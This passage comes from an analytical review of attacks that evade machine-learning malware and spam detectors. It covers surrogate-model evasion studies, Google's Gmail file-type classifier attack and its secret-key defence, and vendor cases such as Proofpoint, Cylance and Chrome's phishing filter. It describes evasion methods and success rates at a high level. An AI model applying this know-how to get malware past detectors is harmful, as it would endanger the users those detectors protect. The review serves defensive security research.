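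Copying the product more closely did not help the attacks much. GAMMA attacks built on the surrogate that agreed with product 1 on 97.4% of files reduced the product's detection rate from 89% to 56.2%. Those built on the network trained without EMBER, which agreed with the product on no more than 79% of files, reduced it to 57.5%. The surrogate that did best against this product agreed with it on about 92% of files.

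Rigaki and Garcia still see reasons to use a surrogate. Developing disguises on a product took a long time, and they stopped one run after 24 hours. A connected product may show the vendor what the attacker is doing. They also argue that public classifiers will fall behind as malware changes, while an attacker can retrain a surrogate, although they didn't test this. A surrogate might be more valuable in attacks that use its gradients, which neither of their methods did.

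After MAB finds a version that evades the model, it removes every change that isn't needed for evasion. The reduced versions were more successful than the full ones against research models but less successful against the products. This fits Biggio and colleagues' advice to go well past the surrogate's boundary, and it means MAB's results below probably understate what the full versions would have achieved.

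### Connecting the products

Rigaki and Garcia then connected the four products to the internet, let them update, and had them rescan the same files. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of files the product detected offline, followed by the share it detected once connected. The disguises come from the surrogates trained on both the product's answers and EMBER.

| Product | Unmodified malware | Disguised with MAB | Disguised with GAMMA |
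|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0%, then 88.9% | 79.5%, then 80.6% | 56.2%, then 58.2% |
| 2 | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then almost 100% | 98.8%, then 97.8% |
| 3 | 77.1%, then 99.3% | 68.4%, then 95.6% | 47.7%, then 82.1% |
| 4 | 82.5%, then 99.9% | 78.9%, then 94.2% | 76.6%, then 99.9% |

Product 3 missed almost a quarter of the unmodified malware offline and less than 1% online. GAMMA lowered its detection rate by 29 percentage points offline and 17 online, but the product still detected more of the disguised files online than it did of the originals offline. GAMMA had no effect on product 4 once that product was online. Going online barely improved product 1, which remained easy to evade.

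Experiments on disconnected products, such as the MEME test on Microsoft Defender, can therefore be badly misleading, though how misleading depends on the product. The paper's own headline figure, an evasion rate above 40% for products 1 and 3, comes from the offline tests and includes the 11% and 23% of files that these products missed before modification.

In the online test, connecting a product to the internet gave it access to the vendor's servers and also updated its local database, so Rigaki and Garcia could not tell which of the two led to a detection. The malware was also several years old, as in the MEME test, and the connection would probably help less against new malware.

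### AVHunter

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues published a much larger study of a system called AVHunter, which targeted ten commercial products and one open-source scanner, ClamAV. They gathered 241,070 programs, about half of them malicious, and trained a separate surrogate for each product on five sixths of the programs. On the rest, the surrogates agreed with their targets 97.43% of the time on average. Rigaki and Garcia's two best designs, retrained on the same data, reached 94.67% and 94.50%.

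High agreement is more informative here than it was for Rigaki and Garcia's four products, because these products made more mistakes. They classified 91.46% of the files correctly on average, so a surrogate that always gave the true label would have scored six points below AVHunter. One product classified only 66% of files correctly, yet its surrogate agreed with it on 98%, so the surrogate must have learned a good deal about which malware the product misses.

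Yang and colleagues then used the surrogates to guide two general methods of evasion, GAMMA and MalGuise, the latter introduced by Ling and colleagues. Both relied only on the surrogate's verdicts. Despite the surrogates' close agreement with the real products, GAMMA evaded those products in only 9.43% of cases on average and MalGuise in 20.87%. Success varied widely by product, from about 2% to 36% for GAMMA and from 5% to 55% for MalGuise.

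Unlike ordinary surrogates, AVHunter's also estimate which parts of a file led the product to detect it. When Yang and colleagues used this estimate to guide the disguise, the average evasion rate rose to 83.78%, and the rate was at least 75% against every product.

They had good evidence that the estimate was related to the products' real grounds for detection. ClamAV publishes its signatures, so the researchers could check its surrogate's training data against them. They could identify the part that matched a signature in nearly 97% of the malicious files, and in 97.39% of those files it overlapped with what AVHunter had identified from ClamAV's scan results alone. On new files, the surrogates found 85% of the decisive points across the 11 products, although more than a third of the regions they picked out contained none.

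The jump from 20.87% to 83.78% may not be due entirely to the estimate, because the more successful method also changed files differently from GAMMA and MalGuise. Yang and colleagues report no trial that applied the same kind of change to randomly chosen parts of the file, which would have shown how much the choice of parts contributed.

Another useful comparison is with an attacker who works on the products directly. Ling and colleagues had run MalGuise on five products, without surrogates, and evaded them in 11% to 71% of cases. Three of those products also appear in the AVHunter study:

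| Product | MalGuise guided by the product | MalGuise guided by AVHunter's surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | 31.9% | 6.4% |
| McAfee | 48.8% | 30.5% |
| Kaspersky | 11.3% | 26.3% |

The surrogate did worse than the real product in two cases, as Rigaki and Garcia's results would suggest. The order was reversed for Kaspersky, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different malware and different versions of the products.

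### Copying verdicts and copying their grounds

These results seem contradictory. Demetrio and colleagues used a public classifier that had not been trained on any product's outputs, and the number of engines detecting their malware fell by a quarter. Yang and colleagues' surrogates matched their targets on more than 97% of files, but the same method guided by those surrogates succeeded less than 10% of the time.

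Much of the conflict disappears if we distinguish a product's verdicts from the features it bases them on. Suppose a product detects a malware family by a particular sequence of bytes, and programs in that family also have an unusual mix of byte values. A surrogate trained on the product's verdicts may learn to recognise the mix but not the sequence. It will still agree with the product on every unmodified member of the family.

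An attacker who rehearses on this surrogate will alter the mix of bytes until the surrogate passes the file, but the product will still detect the file because the sequence is still there. A change that disrupted the sequence and left the mix almost the same would get the file past the product, but the attacker would discard that change because the surrogate would still flag the file. The same problem arose in the earlier example of a detector with two features that were always equal in ordinary files.

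Song and colleagues had already found signs of this difference. They disguised malware against two research models and three commercial products, then reduced each successful disguise to the changes it needed. The research models failed mainly when the overall distribution of a file's bytes changed. Very small changes had almost no effect on them but often defeated the commercial products. Disguises also carried over better between detectors that seemed to work in similar ways.

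Song and colleagues' learning method evaded detection about as often as random changes did against one of the three products, which appeared to rely mostly on signatures. Against the other two, which seemed to make more use of learned models, its evasion rate was 8 to 9 points higher than that of random changes. Such differences could explain why only some of the products that Demetrio and colleagues tested were so vulnerable to disguises developed on EMBER's classifier. This is an inference, because vendors don't say how much weight their products give to each component.

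A further test by Yang and colleagues suggests that surrogates trained only on verdicts are too easy to evade. They modified 2,000 malicious files in common ways. Rigaki and Garcia's two designs still flagged 63% and 59% of the files they had originally detected, while AVHunter's surrogates flagged 90%. If the antivirus products also still flagged most of these files, an attacker using the older designs would see many evasions that would fail against the products. Yang and colleagues do not report the products' verdicts on the modified files, so this test alone cannot show which surrogates matched the products more closely.

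The distinction also affects what a vendor can do. An attack like AVHunter's has to use the product's responses to work out what triggers detection, and *Signature Knowledge Shielding* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to make those responses less revealing.

### How quickly a copy goes out of date

Vendors update their products constantly, so a surrogate might soon become outdated. Yang and colleagues checked this by giving the same test files to later versions of seven of the products. The surrogates' average agreement with them fell from 97.53% to 96.39% after three months and to 95.94% after seven. Agreement with Microsoft Defender fell most, from 97.29% to 95.00%, while agreement with ESET fell by only 0.21 points.

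The disguises lost effectiveness faster than the surrogates did. Seven months later, Yang and colleagues rescanned the files they had disguised using AVHunter's estimates. The evasion rate had fallen by 7.26 percentage points on average and by 16.08 against Defender. Most of the disguises still worked, which suggests that vendors seldom withdraw or rewrite the checks that detect older malware.

Both results probably understate how fast a criminal's surrogate would age. The test files stayed the same for seven months, so the experiment measured how the products' treatment of old files had changed, not whether the surrogates could predict verdicts on new malware. The researchers also worked in isolated environments, but once an attacker uses a disguised file on real victims, vendors can obtain it and write a signature for it.

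### Conditions that favoured the attacker

All these experiments tested static scanning, but a file that passes a scan may still be caught when it runs. Song and colleagues tested this by running 30 modified ransomware programs that had evaded static scanning. Two of the three products blocked them. The third let all 30 encrypt the victim's files while it was offline, but its online version detected every one. Rigaki and Garcia's online tests partly addressed this limitation, but Yang and colleagues' evasion rates don't account for cloud checks or monitoring of a program's behaviour.

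AVHunter also needed an average of about 67 queries per malicious file to learn the grounds for a detection, which comes to millions of queries for each product. The researchers could make that many because they had installed the products, and most of the products didn't strictly limit scanning. A vendor that ran its detector on its own servers could see such an attack and stop it. Rigaki and Garcia's 4,000 queries would be much easier to hide, but the attacker gained much less from them.

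The choice of files also made the task easier. Yang and colleagues concentrated on malware whose detection depended on fewer than 20 points in the file, which was true of 93% of the files they examined. They acknowledge that this restriction may favour simple detections. No file was larger than 1 MB. They also divided the files between training and testing by type of malware rather than by date, so variants of the same program may have appeared in both sets. A signature that matched files in the surrogate's training data could then also match a test file, which would make the reason for detection easier to guess than it would be for a new malware family.

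Finally, Yang and colleagues checked only 48 programs to see whether the malware still worked after modification. With their most successful method, 44 of the 48 (92%) did, but with so few programs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 97%. The evasion rate was 83.78%, but if 92% of the files that evaded detection still worked, only about 77% of the malware would have been both undetected and working.

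## A production system examined from inside: Gmail's file-type classifier

Researchers who test an antivirus product from outside usually have to guess which of its layers caught a file or let it through. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) did not have this problem when they studied Gmail for *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. They worked at Google and Google DeepMind, and several of them had helped build the component they attacked, a machine-learning part of Gmail's malware detection. They tried the attack on Gmail itself with the Gmail team's permission, then helped repair the weakness.

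### A classifier that chooses the scanner

The component, Magika, is a neural network that identifies a file's type but does not judge whether the file is malicious. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Magika* that the most capable malware scanners specialise in one kind of file, such as Office documents, and that running all of them on every attachment would take too many resources. Gmail therefore checks an attachment for known signatures, uses Magika and some older rules to identify its type, and sends it to the scanner for that type.

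Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The version in the study recognised 113 types. Fratantonio and colleagues trained it on 24 million files, and it correctly identified about 99% of a separate set of test files. It takes about six milliseconds per file on an ordinary processor, which matters because Gmail's attachment scanner handles hundreds of billions of files a week. According to Google's release announcement, *Magika* (2024), better identification let the company send 11% more files to its specialised scanners for malicious documents.

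This arrangement gives an attacker a second way to get malware past Gmail. The attacker can disguise the file's type so that Gmail sends the file to a scanner that checks for something else, rather than having to hide the malware from the scanner best suited to detect it.

### A surrogate identical to the target

Google published Magika's code and trained parameters in February 2024, when Gmail was already using the classifier. Fratantonio and colleagues warned that attackers could use the open model to find small changes to files that would make it misclassify them, though they thought it might be difficult to keep the altered files usable.

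Nasr and colleagues sent sample files through Gmail and found that its classifier behaved like the published one. The two had the same parameters at the time, so anyone could download a perfect surrogate and have white-box access to this part of Gmail without querying it.

To measure how much this helped, Nasr and colleagues took 1,130 files, ten of each of the 113 types, and adapted a method two of them had helped develop for attacking language models. The method uses the gradient to find the bytes that most affect the classification, tries new values for them, keeps the best change and repeats.

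The first test did not require the altered files to work. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of them, and more than half needed fewer than three changes. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, so an attacker can ignore the rest. Five bytes are 0.3% of what Magika reads, a far larger share than they are of a file of several megabytes.

The second test required valid files and covered seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel and Linux programs. Nasr and colleagues changed only bytes that do not affect how a file opens or what it does. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases, and changing more fooled it on every file. Office documents needed the most changes.

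The figure of 13 bytes thus comes from far fewer than 1,130 files, and from only 70 if the researchers used the same ten files for each of the seven formats. Most of the files were probably harmless. They came from Magika's own test set, and Fratantonio and colleagues had excluded any VirusTotal file that an antivirus engine flagged, because malware is more likely to obscure its type. Testing on harmless files matters less for a file-type classifier than for a malware detector, but Magika may behave differently on real malware.

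The researchers also seem to have counted any wrong type as a success. If Magika misclassifies a Word document as a spreadsheet, Gmail may still send the document to a scanner for Office files. The share of files that would reach an unsuitable scanner could therefore be below 90%.

### One message through Gmail

For the test on Gmail itself, Nasr and colleagues chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, so that signatures would be unlikely to catch it. They altered the file until Magika no longer recognised it as a PDF, then sent it to a second account of their own, and Gmail delivered it.

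The researchers do not report how often such an attack would succeed. They also had to get around Gmail's other rules for identifying files, and the way they did this made the attachment less useful to a criminal. The attachment opened normally on one version of Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the victim to take an extra step, and some people would be suspicious of such a file.

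Nasr and colleagues say that Gmail would have detected the malware if the file had reached the right scanner, but they do not report sending a version that got around the other rules and left Magika's classification unchanged. The demonstration therefore shows that malware could get through the whole system, but not how much fooling Magika contributed.

### Keeping the production model private

The obvious fix is to replace the published model in production with a private one, and Nasr and colleagues tested several ways of making one. They assumed the attacker had Magika's published design and training code, could collect similar files, and knew how the defence worked, but did not know the private model's parameters or other secrets. To simulate this attacker, they gathered 20 million files and trained their own surrogates.

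They began with an easy change, retraining the same network with a different random starting point and a different order of training files. Attacks that changed ten bytes then succeeded 35% of the time when developed on one surrogate, compared with 90% when the attacker had the target's own parameters.

Much of the protection disappeared when the attacker used an ensemble, looking for changes that fooled several surrogates at once. Adding even a second surrogate noticeably raised the success rate, which rose further with more surrogates and approached that of an attack on the target itself.

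Errors that all the surrogates share remain in an ensemble, but here the target shared them too, because it had the same design and had learned from similar files. An ensemble would probably help an attacker less against a commercial antivirus product, whose design and training data are private.

An attacker could train the extra surrogates on modest hardware. Fratantonio and colleagues trained Magika in just under seven days on a single consumer graphics card, so ten surrogates would take about ten weeks on one card, or one week on ten cards. The network was already very accurate after the first few of its 30 passes through the data, so an attacker who accepted less accurate copies could finish much sooner.

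Nasr and colleagues next gave the private model a different architecture from the published one, which made the published model a poorer surrogate than one with the target's own architecture. The attacker responded by training surrogates with randomly chosen numbers and sizes of layers and keeping those that were at least 95% accurate. The attacker had to change fewer bytes as this mixed ensemble grew, although Nasr and colleagues say that the ensemble could not guarantee success against a defender with substantial computing power.

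They then changed which parts of a file the private model reads. It still received 1,536 bytes, but the positions and lengths of the three pieces were secret and could differ from the published ones by up to a few hundred bytes. Some of the attacker's changes might now fall outside those pieces, and others would appear at unexpected positions in the model's input. Attacks developed on a single surrogate became much less successful.

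The attacker could again make up for the missing information by training more models. Nasr and colleagues trained up to 4,096 surrogates, each with its own randomly chosen positions, and the success rate rose above 90%. This worked because the secret had few enough plausible values that an attacker could cover many of them at once. An attacker who could also see the target's answers to test files could narrow down the likely positions and needed less computing power.

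### Training on altered files

Nasr and colleagues also tried adversarial training, as McFadden and colleagues had with Android malware detectors. They altered training files to fool the published model, changing at most 5, 10 or 15 bytes in each, and trained a private model on both the altered and the original files.

Each model resisted attacks that changed no more bytes than the limit used in its training. Beyond that limit, the attacks' success rate rose quickly to nearly 100%. The training also reduced accuracy on unaltered files, from 99% to 97% with a limit of ten bytes and to below 90% with a limit of 15.

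A two-percentage-point drop in accuracy would give 20 million more files the wrong type for every billion classified. The true number would differ because the test set, unlike email, had roughly equal numbers of each type, but Nasr and colleagues judged the loss too large for a service of Gmail's size. They also noted that an attacker could train surrogates in the same way, and they did not pursue the approach further.

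### Making the published model a worse surrogate

Google could also make the published model less helpful to attackers without changing the private one. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) proposed this for companies that keep a large model on their servers and release a small version for phones. In its experiments on image classifiers, an attacker with the small version needed 10 to 100 times fewer queries to fool the large one.

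Their remedy, called similarity unpairing, gives the published model some further training to minimise

classification error + λ × R

where R is the alignment between the gradients of the published and private models, the same quantity as in the theory of transfer, and λ sets how much weight it receives. The published model should remain accurate while its gradients stop pointing in useful directions.

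On a collection of small photographs, the defence's best setting cut the success rate of a query attack guided by the published model from 100% to 15%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The defence was much less effective on the larger ImageNet collection. When Hong and colleagues compressed a model for use on a phone and then applied the defence, the same type of attack still succeeded 97% of the time, but needed about 18 times as many queries.

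Nasr and colleagues found that unpairing made the published Magika model a worse surrogate without significantly affecting its accuracy. But the attacker could use the same training objective to make more models from the published one. With enough of these, the attack needed far fewer changed bytes to succeed 90% of the time.

Hong and colleagues aimed only to keep publication from making the private model easier to attack. Even if unpairing achieved this for Magika, an attacker could still collect files and train surrogates from scratch.

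### A secret key

An attacker who trained enough models or changed enough bytes could defeat any of these defences, so Nasr and colleagues looked for a secret that the attacker could not approximate by training. Their final design uses a secret key and a modified form of the AES encryption standard to scramble the 1,536 bytes before they reach the network. The network is trained from the start on files scrambled with that key, so it learns what a PDF or a ZIP archive looks like in scrambled form.

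The idea comes from earlier work on images. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy's *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) started from Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Their key determined how to rearrange an image's pixels before classification. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) proposed scrambling each small block of an image separately, which preserves the image's overall layout. Shumailov, Gao and colleagues' *Sitatapatra* (2019) built the key into the network instead.

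A key helps because it makes the surrogate and the private model respond differently to the same change in a file. Suppose an attacker finds that changing a certain byte makes the surrogate misclassify a PDF. The surrogate receives that byte only after it has been scrambled with the attacker's key. Gmail's key scrambles the same byte differently, and the result may not affect the private model at all. Keeping the parameters secret did not have this effect, because two ordinary networks trained on similar files tend to respond to the same bytes in similar ways.

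The attacker cannot try every key either. Even the shortest AES keys have 2¹²⁸ possible values, whereas the secret positions in the earlier defence could vary by only a few hundred bytes. But transfer depends on whether models with different keys still share weaknesses, which only an experiment can determine.

### Why one round of encryption

AES divides its input into blocks of 16 bytes, so Magika's 1,536 bytes make 96 blocks. It then substitutes, rearranges and mixes the bytes within each block over several rounds. A change to one byte affects four bytes after one standard round and all 16 after two.

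Full AES uses at least ten rounds, after which two blocks that differ in a single byte have nothing recognisable in common. This protects the data but hurts a classifier, which identifies a PDF by its resemblance to other PDFs. Nasr and colleagues found that accuracy dropped significantly as they added rounds, while one round disrupted transfer with little effect on accuracy. They also encrypted each block separately, so that identical blocks remain identical after scrambling. Accuracy fell much more with an alternative mode in which each block's result depends on the blocks before it.

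One round of AES would be far too weak to protect a confidential message, but Gmail needs to hide only the key from the sender, not the file. Taran and colleagues point out that an attacker who could see the output of such a scrambling step could easily work out the key.

The network's parameters must stay secret as well. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) defeated an earlier keyed defence for images without knowing its key. They assumed that the attacker had the trained classifier, and trained a replacement for the secret step that let the classifier recognise ordinary images again and let them calculate gradients. Their own, more complicated keyed defence hindered this attack, but their success against the earlier one suggests that a leak of Gmail's parameters could be dangerous even if the key stayed secret.

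### How well the key worked

To test the defence, Nasr and colleagues trained 512 surrogates with different keys and random starting points, then searched for changes that fooled all of them at once. About 20% of these attacks succeeded when they changed 50 bytes.

| What the attacker worked on | Bytes changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The production model itself, ignoring file formats | 5 | 90% |
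| The production model itself, keeping seven formats valid | 13 | 90% |
| One surrogate of a retrained private model | 10 | 35% |
| 512 surrogates of a private model with a secret key | 50 | About 20% |

The last two tests apparently did not require valid files, so an attacker who needed working malware would probably do worse. The defence adds less than a microsecond of running time per file.

The attacker in the last test had considerable resources. Giving 512 surrogates the same training as Magika would take almost ten years on one graphics card, or about five weeks on 100. But the attack on the hidden positions used up to 4,096 surrogates, and there is no comparable result for the key, so a larger ensemble might do better.

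The surrogates may have contributed little to the 20%. Nasr and colleagues suspect that some of the successes were ordinary mistakes by a classifier given heavily altered files, because changing enough bytes at random also fools it. This is good evidence that the key stops attacks on the surrogates from transferring to Gmail's classifier, but it is less reassuring about Gmail's security, since an attacker who can succeed with random changes doesn't need a surrogate.

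Attackers can change more than 50 bytes of a malware file. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker has no reason to limit the changes as long as the malware still works, and that most common binary formats leave room to alter more than 1,000 bytes near the start of the file. Counting changed bytes is useful for comparing defences, but it doesn't measure how much work an attacker has to do.

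### After the repair

Google deployed the keyed version in Gmail, and Nasr and colleagues report that none of their attacks still work against it. Google's *Magika* project page, as of July 2026, says that Drive and Safe Browsing also use Magika to route files, but the study reports the repair only for Gmail.

The public model is still available without a key. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), published the month after the study, describes a version that recognises more than 200 file types and mentions over a million downloads a month, but does not discuss resistance to attack. An organisation that uses the public model to decide which security scans a file receives has the same weakness Gmail had, because attackers can download an identical copy.

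The key does not stop query attacks. Nasr and colleagues report that attacking the protected model directly would succeed more often than relying on surrogates. Direct attacks would be harder against Gmail than in the laboratory, because a sender would probably have to infer Magika's output from whether an attachment arrived, which also depends on other parts of the system. The study does not measure how many attempts an attacker would need against Gmail.

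It is also unclear whether a keyed step would work for the malware scanners themselves. Nasr and colleagues suspect that Magika copes with scrambling because file types differ so much, and expect that harder tasks could lose more accuracy. Results on photographs support this concern. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) tested a keyed defence that lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures from 80% to 72%. A malicious program can differ from a harmless one in only a few details, and a scanner that lost that much accuracy would miss far more malware or flag far too many harmless files.

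## Security exercises and vulnerability reports

Many published attacks on working security products have far less documentation than the Gmail study. A specialist attacks a product, or a system belonging to their own employer, and describes the result in a talk, a blog post or a vulnerability report. One success is enough to show that a weakness exists, so the specialist seldom reports how many attempts failed and almost never compares the attack with a simpler one. The advantage of these attacks over laboratory experiments is that the target may be a real product, set up as a customer might use it.

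MITRE's ATLAS catalogue collects such cases. It labels attacks by real offenders "Incidents" and tests by researchers "Exercises". All the attacks on detectors that this section takes from ATLAS are Exercises.

### A spam engine with visible scores

The clearest example of a surrogate attack on a commercial product is the one on Proofpoint's mail filter, Email Protection. In 2019 researchers at the security firm Silent Break Security noticed that the filter wrote numerical scores into email headers, the technical lines that accompany a message. According to MITRE, they sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores and trained a neural network to predict one of them from the words in each email. That score generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer messages. The researchers used the network to find which words affected the score most, then wrote malicious emails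 that the real filter scored favourably.

The filter was easier to copy than an antivirus product would be. Its score had 999 possible values, so it could carry about ten times as much information as a yes-or-no verdict. The researchers also did not need to know which features the filter used, because the words of an email were a good enough substitute.

The case is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) says that an attacker could build a "copy-cat" model from the scores and use it to write emails that score better. NIST classifies the flaw as an "Incorrect Comparison", a category meant for programming errors. The category fits badly because the filter's scoring worked as intended, and the problem was that outsiders could see the scores.

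Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) gives the flaw a revised severity of 3.7 out of 10, which is low. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the same figure, along with 4.3, or medium, on an older version of the scale. The 3.7 is based on a small loss of confidential information and no other harm, so it covers the leak of the scores but not the harm that a malicious email could do in someone's inbox.

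### Proofpoint's reply

Proofpoint argued that the copied engine was only a small part of its customers' protection. The engine detects spam, while other components look for viruses and malware. The researchers predicted an intermediate score that the product does not use directly to block messages. Most customers also run a second spam engine that updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so a copy trained on a batch of old scores would be of little use against it. Proofpoint also said that it updates its spam rules every five minutes.

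Proofpoint recommended a change of settings instead of a software patch. It advised customers to have the filter reject mail to addresses that do not exist, because other mail systems might otherwise return those messages to the sender with the scores attached. Customers could also stop adding the scores to headers, which the company says does not affect detection.

MITRE and Proofpoint disagree about what the score does. According to MITRE, the filter labels an email as spam if its overall score is too low, and the researchers bypassed the filter. If Proofpoint is right, a good intermediate score might help an email but not be enough to get it delivered. Neither account includes the number of malicious emails that reached an inbox, with or without the second engine. Proofpoint had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but only it could see how its engines worked together.

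The case shows that outsiders could copy part of a commercial filter using information it exposed, and that what they learned from the copy also applied to the filter's own scores. It does not show that the attack would have worked on a customer who followed Proofpoint's advice. It also lacks a comparison with emails reworded by guesswork. Adding words has worked well against other spam filters, so a spammer might have done nearly as well without a copy.

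### Kaspersky's test of its own design

Some antivirus products calculate a file's features on the customer's computer and send only those to a model on the vendor's servers, because uploading whole files would use too much bandwidth and raise legal problems. An attacker who takes the product apart can learn how it calculates the features, but still has no direct access to the model. *How to confuse antimalware neural networks* (2021), by the antivirus company Kaspersky, tests how much this knowledge would help an attacker.

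The target was a neural network that Kaspersky describes as similar to the one in its product. The company trained it on about 300 million files and set its threshold so that it flagged only one harmless file in 100,000. At that setting, the network detected about 60% of malware. Most of the laboratory experiments described earlier used much looser thresholds.

Kaspersky first attacked the network with full access to its parameters. The attack could add material to a file but not change what was already there, and it defeated about 89% of the detections. If the same rates held throughout, the share of malware the network detected would have fallen from 60% to about 7%.

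The company then trained surrogates with different numbers and sizes of layers on files the target had not been trained on. It labelled those files with either the complete product's verdicts or those of the target network alone. Disguises developed on the surrogates defeated the target about as often as those developed with full access to it, and sometimes more often, although they took more steps to find.

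These results are strong evidence that knowing the features can make up for not having the model, but weaker evidence about getting real malware past Kaspersky's product, because the attack partly changed lists of features instead of actual files. The network represents a file's text strings as a row of bits, and a single string turns on several of them. For simplicity, the attack turned on one bit at a time without finding a real string that would do so. Kaspersky says this made almost no difference. It did not report a comparison with random additions.

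Kaspersky also does not describe sending the disguised files through the whole product. It argues that fooling one model would not by itself get malware past the other models, the detection rules and the human analysts who examine difficult cases. The complete product caught a good deal of malware that the network missed, which gives this argument some support.

Kaspersky also tried several defences. Training a second network on the first one's scores did not help, and neither did adding random noise to the training data. Scoring each file several times with random parts of the network switched off was more promising, because the scores of disguised malware varied more than those of unmodified malware. This method could detect half of the disguised files while wrongly flagging about 10% of the unmodified ones. But the unmodified files were also malware, so the test does not show how many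 harmless files the method would flag.

### Two tests at Palo Alto Networks

Palo Alto Networks, a network security company, contributed two cases from 2020 to ATLAS. One concerned a detector of command-and-control traffic, the messages between malware and the server that directs it. According to MITRE's entry, the company's researchers followed a published design and trained a model on the headers of about 33 million harmless and 27 million malicious web messages. The model caught about 99% of the malicious messages and flagged about 0.01% of the harmless ones, which was similar to the performance of the company's production model.

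The researchers kept altering malicious headers until "the model" classified them as harmless with more than 80% confidence. The entry names the company's detection system as the target but does not make clear whether "the model" was the production one or the stand-in. If the researchers tested the altered traffic only on the stand-in, they rehearsed the attack but never found out whether it would also work on the production model. Because they worked for the vendor, they could check that their data and results resembled those of the production model, whereas an outsider would have to guess.

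The other case concerned machine-generated domain names. Some malware calculates a long list of web addresses and tries them until one leads to its operator, so blocking a few of them is pointless. Detectors try to recognise such names by their odd spelling. The researchers tested a publicly available detector on about 50 million names produced by 64 malware families. It was more than 70% accurate on only 16 of the families. After they made one small, generic change to each name, it detected fewer than 25% of the names from each of those 16 families.

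MITRE again lists the company's own product as the target, though the published figures come from the public detector. MITRE also says that the same change defeats most detectors of this kind, but gives no detection rates for any others. Someone using such a generic change would have little need for an accurate copy of a particular product. Made-up names like these are also unusually easy to alter because they have no meaning to preserve, although the malware and its operator must still agree on the new ones.

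### Recovering a model

The attackers in these cases imitated a model or used a similar one. When a detector runs on the user's own computer, an attacker can sometimes extract the original instead. Liang, Su and colleagues did this with the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser, which had more than a billion users at the time (*Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, 2016).

The filter was a logistic regression with 2,130 rules about features such as words on the page or parts of its web address. Chrome asked Google's servers to check the address of any page that scored at least 0.5 out of 1, and let other pages through without that check.

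Liang and colleagues read the weights from the browser's memory while it ran. Finding out what the rules referred to was harder, because Google had replaced each feature with a hash, a number calculated from the original text that cannot be turned back into it. They calculated the hashes of large numbers of likely words and addresses and looked for matches. They fully recovered 1,807 rules (84.8%) and partly recovered another 196.

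They then used the recovered rules to disguise 100 real phishing pages, either by adding features that lowered the score or by removing ones that raised it. Both methods got all 100 pages past the filter in the latest version of Chrome, with only a few feature changes per page on average. But Chrome also checked addresses against lists of known phishing sites, so it could still block a disguised page once it appeared on a list.

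An attacker who recovers a model need not worry about whether the attack will transfer, because the rehearsal uses the target's own weights. The attacker can also see any gaps in the recovered model. Liang and colleagues knew that they had failed to decode any feature in 127 rules, whereas someone who trains a surrogate usually cannot tell where it differs from the target. But recovery requires access to the software and the skill to take it apart, and the attacker may have to repeat some of the work when the vendor changes the model. Imitating a model requires only its answers or similar data, so it can also be used against a detector on a remote server.

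A recovered model can also become a surrogate for a different product, as Google's filter did in the earlier experiment with Bitdefender TrafficLight.

Liang and colleagues concluded that hiding the code would make recovery take more time and resources but would not prevent it. Google later added a neural network that examines an image of the page. *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (Miao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports that disguised pages completely bypassed this classifier too while still looking convincing.

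### The Cylance bypass

A well-known bypass of Cylance, an antivirus product that relied heavily on machine learning, also involved no surrogate. MITRE says that researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber studied Cylance's patents and public talks, then examined the product and learned from its detailed logs how it scored files. They found that a second model could override the main one and mark a file as safe, and they exploited this by adding material from trusted programs to malware.

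CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an official vulnerability notice, lists a reported success rate for the bypass of about 85% on the malicious files tested. Cylance found a rate of 50% in its own tests. The notice does not explain the difference, but states that an attacker would need little effort either way.

Part of the reason may be the product's unusual second model. Kaspersky looked for a single addition that would hide any malware from its network, but the one it tried defeated only 17% of detections. A small set of additions defeated 25% to 30%. Kaspersky made them by averaging successful disguises, so a more careful search might have done better.

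Skylight Cyber published its findings on 18 July 2019, and Cylance released a patch on 21 July. The company added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance said it had fully fixed the problem. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published bypass and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features would almost certainly be enough for attackers to build other bypasses. It based this judgment mainly on experience with neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition.

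| Case | Source of the stand-in | What the attacker learned from the product | Was the live system tested? | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint | The filter's own scores | Scores in email headers | Yes, but no delivery rate | Disputed the impact and recommended settings |
| Kaspersky | New files labelled by the product or the target network | How it calculates features | No, a similar network | Tested defences on the network |
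| Palo Alto Networks, traffic | A published design and similar data | Nothing reported | Unclear | Published its own test |
| Palo Alto Networks, domain names | A public detector | Nothing reported | Unclear | Published its own test |
| Chrome | None; the model was recovered | Weights and most of the rules | Yes, 100 of 100 pages passed | Later added an image classifier |
| Cylance | None; the product was examined directly | How it scores files | Yes, 50% or 85% of files passed | Released a patch within three days |

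### ATLAS as evidence

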